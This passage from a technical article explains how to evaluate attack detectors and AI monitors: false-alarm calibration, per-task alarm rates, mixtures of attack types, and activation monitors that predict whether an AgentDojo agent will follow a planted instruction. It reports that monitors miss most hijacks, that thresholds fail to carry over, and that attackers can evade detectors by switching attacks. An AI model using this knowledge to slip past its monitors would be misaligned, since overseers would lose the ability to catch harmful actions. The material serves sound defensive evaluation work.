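|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

For small rates, the number is close to 3/α. Conversely, an evaluator who sees no false alarms on m benign inputs can conclude with 95% confidence that the FPR is below about 3/m. The earlier limit of about 0.4% for the text classifier that Abbasi and colleagues tested came from 825 benign sessions without a false alarm.

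With the minimum of 59 benign inputs, the threshold is safe but often much too strict. On average, one new benign input in 60 scores above the highest of the 59, so the average FPR is about 1.7%, while 5% is permitted. The example detector catches 45% of attacks at an FPR of 1.7% and 64% at 5%. With 500 benign inputs, the rule of Tong and colleagues allows a threshold at the 17th highest score. The average FPR is then 3.4%, and the detector catches about 57% of attacks.

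Some methods give weaker guarantees and need fewer inputs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares two guarantees for monitors that check a language model's output as it is written. One keeps the FPR within the limit on average over all possible calibration sets, and the other keeps it within the limit for, say, 95% of them. By the paper's formula, 19 benign examples are enough for the average guarantee at a limit of 5%. But with 19 examples and the threshold at the highest score, the chance that the true FPR exceeds 5% is 0.95^19, or 38%. In the paper's experiments on mathematical reasoning, the average guarantee led to a higher TPR, as expected from its less cautious thresholds. The stronger guarantee is more useful to an operator who calibrates once and then relies on the result for months.

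Both guarantees require the calibration inputs to resemble the inputs the detector receives in use. This is why the thresholds that *Beyond AUROC* set on curated prompts failed on real users' prompts.

### False alarms per row and per task

As noted earlier, a detector that scores each of an agent's tool outputs separately can stop a whole task with a single false alarm. Each score is a row of data, and the FPR per task is the share of benign tasks with a false alarm in at least one row. With a false positive rate of p per row and n independent rows,

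FPR per task = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Rows per task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR per task at 5% per row | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

To keep the FPR per task at 5% with ten independent rows, the operator would need an FPR of about 0.5% per row.

Rows from the same task are rarely independent. With ten rows per task and an FPR of 5% per row, the FPR per task can range from 5%, if the rows in a task always raise false alarms together, to 50%, if no two ever do. Neither the FPR per row nor an AUROC calculated over rows therefore determines the FPR per task.

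Schirmer and colleagues avoid the problem by calibrating on whole sequences. Their monitor flags a sequence if any step crosses the threshold, and they count each safe sequence once, however many of its steps would trigger an alarm. If high scores trigger the alarm, this means setting the threshold from the highest score in each benign task. The minimum sample size is then a number of tasks, so 60 tasks with ten rows each count as 60 samples rather than 600.

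### Activation monitors for language-model agents

Xueping Gao's *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* applies these requirements to monitors that read a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Such a monitor takes little extra compute because it reuses a calculation the model makes anyway, and it can act before the model does any harm.

The study covers four prediction tasks:

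- whether a user's input describes a high-stakes situation
- whether the model Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, judged before it starts to answer
- whether an agent in AgentDojo that has just read a planted instruction will carry it out
- whether an agent will fail a task in SuiteCRM, a web application for managing customers.

Only the AgentDojo task concerns attacks, but all four require a threshold and a limit on false alarms. For each task, Gao compared a monitor that uses visible information such as the text, one that uses activations, and a joint monitor that combines them. The thresholds came from benign calibration units separate from the training and test data, by the same kind of rule as in Tong and colleagues, for FPR limits of 5% and 10% with 95% confidence. Gao fixed them before applying them to the test data, and required a TPR of at least 80% at both limits. These are the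 results of the joint monitors:

| Task | Benign calibration units | AUROC | FPR at the 5% limit | TPR at the 5% limit | FPR at the 10% limit | TPR at the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 0.957 | 0.007 | 0.642 | 0.023 | 0.742 |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 0.024 | 0.719 | 0.091 | 0.782 |
| Hijacks in AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.200 | 0.579 |
| Failures in SuiteCRM | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

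For high-stakes inputs, the calibration set was only slightly larger than the minimum of 59, so the threshold for a 5% FPR had to be the highest benign score. The actual FPR was 0.7%. If benign and positive scores followed equally wide bell curves, a detector with an AUROC of 0.957 would catch about 48% of positives at a 0.7% FPR and 78% at 5%. The monitor's 64.2% therefore doesn't suggest unusually poor scores near the top. Much of the shortfall probably comes from the small calibration set.

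The refusal monitors had far more calibration data, so a lack of data explains less of their shortfall. Even with a 5% threshold that included no safety margin, the activation monitor caught only about 75% of refusals. Of the 969 requests in the refusal test set, 207 also appeared in the training data, so Gao repeated the test on the other 762. On those, the joint monitor's TPR at the 5% limit was 70.7%, almost the same as before.

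Activations did help on these two tasks. At the 5% limit, the joint monitor's TPR exceeded that of the monitor without activations by 26 percentage points for high-stakes inputs and 11 points for refusals. Gao argues only that a good AUROC does not establish that a monitor can raise useful alarms, not that activation monitors fail in general.

On AgentDojo, Gao had the agent attempt each case ten times, because its responses vary between attempts. A case counted as a false alarm if at least one of its safe attempts scored above the threshold, and as a detection if at least one of its hijacked attempts did. The test had 82 cases, of which 44 contained only safe attempts, 7 only hijacked ones and 31 both. This gave 75 cases for measuring false alarms and 38 for measuring detections.

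A secondary monitor, which averaged activations over the whole text of the agent's request to the model, had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% limit. Its AUROC is calculated over single attempts and its TPR over cases, so the two figures are not directly comparable, and Gao leaves this monitor out of a chart of AUROC against TPR. The threshold has to be higher than the highest-scoring safe attempt in nearly every calibration case, so a hijacked attempt can outscore most safe attempts and still fall below it. The main activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.803 over cases and detected two of the 38.

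With 38 positive cases, these rates are imprecise. Still, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the TPR is only about 9% for the monitor that caught none and 18% for the one that caught two. More positive cases would have narrowed these intervals, but neither monitor would have looked useful at this threshold.

The 10% threshold failed for another reason. On calibration data, Gao could state with 95% confidence that the main activation monitor's FPR was below 8.9%. In the test, it raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. The probability of 14 or more would be only 0.17% if calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The test used different user tasks from the calibration set, and the monitors' scores evidently did not carry over to them. The alarms were also unevenly spread across tasks, and at the 5% limit all correct detections were in those involving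 the messaging service Slack.

In SuiteCRM, a unit was a task template. Gao had 23 benign templates for calibration, but an FPR limit of 10% requires 29 and a limit of 5% requires 59. The monitor therefore had no threshold and never raised an alarm. Its FPR was zero, but Gao does not count this as a success, since a monitor that is switched off has the same FPR. The test sessions contained 2,237 scored rows, which would look like ample data if rows were counted instead of templates.

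In an additional experiment on refusals, Gao tested whether full AUROC is the right training goal by training a monitor to maximise partial AUROC up to an FPR of 10% instead, using the highest score in each unit. Full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit the TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A version trained for the 5% limit did worse than the original, with a TPR of 57.4% instead of 71.9%. Gao had seen the test results before trying this, so it only suggests that the two goals can conflict.

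The study has several limitations. The plan for AgentDojo required at least 40 positive cases, but there were only 38, so Gao labels the result as having insufficient support. The SuiteCRM test also missed its planned minimum, with 28 benign templates instead of 29. The tests on high-stakes inputs and refusals were retrospective, since results on those benchmarks were already known. Both agent tests used a single layer of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and AgentDojo covered one kind of attack. The required TPR of 80% was a rule for this project, and Gao did not measure the burden of reviewing alarms or stopping tasks. The four tasks are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often activation monitors fail.

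The AgentDojo results also apply only to a system that may try each task ten times. When Gao recalculated them with one attempt per case, the monitor based on visible information detected 5 of 14 positive cases at the 5% limit, up from 2 of 38 with ten attempts. However, only four of the ten possible single-attempt versions had enough benign cases to set a threshold at that limit.

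## When the attacker chooses the attack

AUROC is the same at every attack rate only if each class's score distribution stays the same, and attackers can change the distribution of attack scores by switching attacks. Suppose the attackers in the example of a million inputs switch to a kind of attack whose scores have a mean of 1 instead of 2. They still send a thousand attacks, but the AUROC falls from 0.921 to 0.760. At the threshold with an FPR of 1%, the detector catches 92 attacks instead of 372.

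The FPR stays at 1% because the benign inputs haven't changed, but a measured TPR holds only while attackers keep using the attacks in the test.

### The AUROC of a mixture

Most test sets contain several types of attack. If all types are compared with the same benign inputs, the AUROC of the whole set is the average of the AUROCs for each type, weighted by each type's share of the attacks:

AUROC = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₖAₖ

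Here w₁ is the share of attacks that belong to type 1, A₁ is the AUROC for that type alone, and so on.

The proof counts pairs of one attack and one benign input. Suppose there are n attacks, of which n₁ belong to type 1, and m benign inputs. Type 1 accounts for n₁ × m pairs, and the detector ranks A₁ × n₁ × m of them correctly, with ties counting half. Each attack belongs to exactly one type, so adding these counts over all types gives the number of correctly ranked pairs for the whole set. Dividing by the total number of pairs, n × m, gives the overall AUROC, in which A₁ has weight n₁/n, or w₁, and likewise for the other types.

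In the earlier set of eight inputs, the three attacks outscore 100%, 80% and 70% of the benign inputs. If the first two belong to one type and the third to another, the AUROCs for the types are 0.9 and 0.7. Their weighted average is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.7 = 0.833, the same overall AUROC as before. The TPR at a fixed threshold is likewise a weighted average of the TPRs for each type.

Suppose 90% of the attacks in a benchmark belong to a type for which a detector has an AUROC of 0.99, and the other 10% to a type for which its AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance. The overall AUROC is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.941. An attacker who is free to choose will use the second type, and the detector's AUROC against that attacker is 0.50.

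The person who assembled the benchmark chose the 10%, and other choices give very different scores for the same detector:

| Share of the type ranked at random | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.985 |
| 10% | 0.941 |
| 50% | 0.745 |
| 90% | 0.549 |

The mix of attacks can also change which detector looks better. A second detector with an AUROC of 0.90 on both types would score lower than the first on this benchmark, but it would score higher if more than about 18% of the attacks were of the type that the first detector ranks at random.

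### Average, per-type and worst-case results

The performance of real detectors varies as much between attack types as it does in this example. In *VoteAlign*, Wan and Yang (2026) compared eight detectors of perturbed images for CLIP, a model that recognises images by matching them with text descriptions. They set one threshold per detector on 50,000 normal images, aiming for an FPR of 0.1%, and then tested five attacks, none of which changes any pixel by more than 3 of 255 brightness levels. The next table gives the TPR of four of the detectors, with an average that weights the attacks equally.

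| Detector | PGD-40 | PGD-100 | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | AutoAttack | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoteAlign | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| TTP | 95.6% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 59.1% | 99.6% | 90.6% | 59.1% |
| CSR | 76.6% | 93.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% | 99.0% | 77.3% | 18.6% |
| Feature Squeezing | 21.5% | 29.3% | 35.8% | 34.8% | 36.6% | 31.6% | 21.5% |

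Without APGD-DLR, the average would be 98.4% for TTP and 92.0% for CSR, and a reader would not see their main weakness. The average also depends on how much the attacks differ. All eight detectors had almost the same TPR for APGD-CE as for AutoAttack, so averaging over the five attacks in effect counts one of them twice.

On average, CSR catches more than twice as many attacks as Feature Squeezing, but its lowest TPR is slightly lower. CSR is the better choice if attackers use a mixture like this one, but neither detector would stop many attacks if attackers know the results and can use any of the five.

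An average across attack types is appropriate when attackers will use a mix of attacks similar to the one in the test. This is plausible when many attackers use the same public tools and don't know which detector they face. Results for each type are more useful, because readers can apply their own weights or look for the lowest score. The jailbreak detectors described earlier had high averages despite failing almost completely on one family of attacks.

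A worst-case AUROC is the minimum over only the attack types that the evaluator tested. Adding a type can lower it but never raise it, so a detector tested on three types may look safer than one tested on twenty. The minimum of several noisy estimates also tends to fall below the true minimum. Suppose a detector's true AUROC is 0.921 for each of ten types, and the test set has 100 attacks of each type and 10,000 benign inputs. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.019, and the lowest of the ten will be about 0.89 on average.

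Some attacks also work only on some inputs. *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark of nine attacks that insert, delete, swap or replace characters and words. One of them failed on a collection of film reviews. Evaluators usually discard attacks that fail to fool the model, so the mix of attacks can differ between datasets even when the evaluators start from the same list.

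### Several attacks on each image

An attacker can also choose a different attack for each input. Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) proposed an evaluation that allows for this in *MEAD*. They apply a group of attacks to each image and discard the altered versions that do not fool the classifier. The image counts as one true positive if the detector raises an alarm on all the remaining versions, and as a false negative if it misses any of them. An alarm on the original image is a false positive, as usual.

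For a threshold detector, this rule gives each image the score of its lowest-scoring successful attack. It can be much stricter than reporting the TPR for the worst attack type. If a detector catches one type of attack on half the images and another type on the other half, its TPR is 50% for each type but zero under MEAD.

Granese and colleagues tested five detectors on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. The next table gives CIFAR-10 results for three of them against attacks that limit the total change to the image. The four attacks on each image differed only in their objective, the quantity an attack tries to increase. The figures are averages over seven perturbation sizes. The last two columns give the FPR at the threshold that catches 95% of attacks.

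| Detector | AUROC, usual objective | AUROC, worst single objective | AUROC, all four (MEAD) | FPR at 95% TPR, usual objective | FPR at 95% TPR, MEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 0.674 | 0.671 | 0.629 | 75.7% | 81.6% |
| KD-BU | 0.700 | 0.698 | 0.509 | 88.6% | 95.7% |
| Feature Squeezing | 0.928 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 25.1% | 64.8% |

The AUROC of NSS, which measures statistical regularities of natural images, fell only slightly. KD-BU uses the classifier's internal features and uncertainty. Its AUROC was about 0.70 or higher for each attack objective alone but close to chance for all four together, because different attacks got past it on different images.

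Feature Squeezing compares the classifier's predictions before and after simplifying the image. Its AUROC fell mainly because of a single objective, so separate results for each objective would have been enough to show the problem. Its AUROC under MEAD is slightly higher than for that objective alone because MEAD also includes images on which the hardest attack fails but another succeeds.

MEAD results can be compared only between detectors tested against the same attacks, because each added attack gives a detector another chance to miss. The detectors in the study are also now old, and Granese and colleagues assumed that attackers do not know the detector. Their results still clearly show that a detector's AUROC against one attack is a poor guide to its AUROC against an attacker with several.

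### Robust detection and robust classification

A stricter standard requires a detector to withstand every perturbation up to a given size, instead of a list of attacks. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that building such a detector is closely related to building a classifier that perturbations cannot fool, a problem on which researchers have long made slow progress.

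In Tramèr's definition, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance ε. An ordinary classifier cannot reject, so to be robust it must label every altered version correctly.

The main theorem turns a detector that is robust at distance ε into a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2. Given a possibly altered image, the new classifier works as follows:

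1. It runs the detector. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier returns the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that image.

If an attacker has moved an image by at most ε/2, the original is within the search range. The detector accepts the original, so the search always finds an image that the detector accepts. Any such image is within ε/2 of the altered image and therefore within ε of the original. The detector is robust at that distance, so the label it gives is correct.

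Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it. With unlimited computing time, the two problems are therefore equally hard, up to this factor of two in perturbation size.

Searching every image within a given distance is computationally intractable for a neural network, so nobody can use the theorem to build a working classifier. The theorem also leaves open whether a fast robust detector could exist without a fast robust classifier. However, the construction needs no additional training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, so a claim of robust detection deserves as much scepticism as the equivalent claim about classification.

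Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best then known. One CIFAR-10 detector claimed 75% accuracy against perturbations of size 2.9, counting rejected attacks as correct. This implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 evaluations had used only fixed attacks, so their figures did not support claims about every perturbation of a given size.

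Results with mathematical guarantees matched the theorem much better. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4/255, which implies a detector with 39% at 8/255. The best guaranteed detector at 8/255 had 37%.

Tramèr could not include detectors whose evaluations reported only an AUROC. The comparison needs an operating point, because it uses the bound

robust error ≤ FPR + share of attacks missed + ordinary classification error

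With an FPR of 20%, 19% of attacks missed and a classification error of 5%, for example, the robust accuracy is at least 56%.

The theorem applies only to perturbations whose size is measured by a metric, which is a distance in the mathematical sense. Tramèr notes that the usual way of measuring stickers and other patches on an image is not a metric.

### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations of perturbation detectors still use widely different measures. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) use AUROC for their main results. Their detector measures how strongly an image matches 70 general text prompts. They give separate results for five attacks, three image collections and three CLIP-style models. AUROC ranged from 0.910 to more than 0.999 when they trained and tested a detector on the same attack,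 and from 0.901 to 0.998 when they trained it on one attack and tested it on the other four.

These separate results let a reader find the worst case among the attacks tested. Vashagh and Razavi-Far do not state the share of attacks in their test sets, but this share does not affect the AUROC. They give a TPR at a fixed FPR in only one experiment, where the full detector had an AUROC of 0.987 and caught 92.9% of attacks at an FPR of 5%. At an attack rate of 0.1%, those rates would give a precision of 1.8%.

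Audio studies often report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the FPR equals the share of attacks missed. Like AUROC, it does not depend on the attack rate. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) study attacks on systems that recognise speakers by voice, and report an equal error rate of 11.2% and an AUROC of 0.95. If 0.1% of recordings were attacked, precision at the equal-error threshold would be 0.8%.

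A mixture of attacks can also hide a detector's weakness against one of them. The collection behind these figures contains about 630,000 attacked recordings made with four methods, and the least common method accounts for 12.4% of them. On a test set with the same mix, a detector that ranked the other three methods perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.95 even if its AUROC for the least common method were only 0.60.

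Balanced test sets are still common in work on audio. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tests synthetic-speech detectors on 600 perturbed synthetic recordings and 600 genuine ones, and reports the equal error rate. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) compare the transcripts that a speech recogniser produces at different numerical precisions. They measure detection by AUROC on 100 recordings and an attacked version of each. A hundred benign recordings are too few to establish an FPR low enough for rare attacks.

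Other evaluations first set a limit on false alarms. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) sets thresholds on clean recordings for a chosen FPR and measures how many attacks exceed them. Wan and Yang do the same for images, and also report the partial AUROC up to an FPR of 0.1%. Their main test has 3,066 successful attacks and 100,000 normal images, so about 3% of it is attacks. VoteAlign raised 27 false alarms on the normal images, an FPR of 0.027%. At an attack rate of 0.1%, its precision would be about 79%, or 73% if the true FPR were at the upper 95% confidence limit of 0.037%.

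That is far better than most results in the preceding sections, and there are enough normal images to support it. But the attacks in Wan and Yang's study target only the classifier, just as those in Wang and colleagues' study target only the speaker recogniser. Vashagh and Razavi-Far, and Pizarro and colleagues, also test attackers who take the detector into account. Detectors generally do worse against such attackers than against those who target only the protected model. VoteAlign's TPR of 99.5% or more therefore applies only to five known attacks, and could be lower against others.

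### An attack rate that depends on the detector

The attack rate can also change in response to the detector. Some attackers may give up once a detector is in place, while others may try again after each failure. Suppose the example detector runs at an FPR of 1%, where it catches 37.2% of attacks, and there are 1,000 attackers and 999,000 benign inputs. The next table compares three ways the attackers might respond, assuming repeated attempts are independent.

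| Response | Attacks sent | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each attacker tries once | 1,000 | 372 | 9,990 | 3.6% | 628 |
| Nine in ten give up, the rest try once | 100 | 37 | 9,990 | 0.4% | 63 |
| Each attacker tries until one attack gets through | 1,592 | 592 | 9,990 | 5.6% | 1,000 |

The AUROC, the TPR and the FPR are the same in every row. Precision is lowest when the detector deters most attackers and highest when every attacker eventually succeeds. An operator who judged the detector by precision alone might switch it off when it was most useful, and the attackers might then return.

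The operator also cannot tell from the number of alarms how attackers have responded. If real alarms drop from 372 to 92, three quarters of the attackers may have left, or all of them may have switched to the harder attack from the start of this section. The operator would need to find some of the missed attacks to know which.

So an estimate of the attack rate that was accurate before deployment may be wrong afterwards, which is another reason to report precision over a range of rates. The attack type can change at the same time, and a report can vary both the rate and the type. The following table does this for TTP, using its FPR of 0.089% and its TPR for two of Wan and Yang's attacks.

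| Attack rate | Precision, PGD-40 (4.4% of attacks missed) | Precision, APGD-DLR (40.9% missed) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 52% | 40% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 6% |

For TTP, precision depends mainly on the attack rate, while the share of attacks that get through depends on which attack is used. An evaluator who tested only PGD-40 would not see how that share varies from attack to attack, even with a wide range of attack rates.
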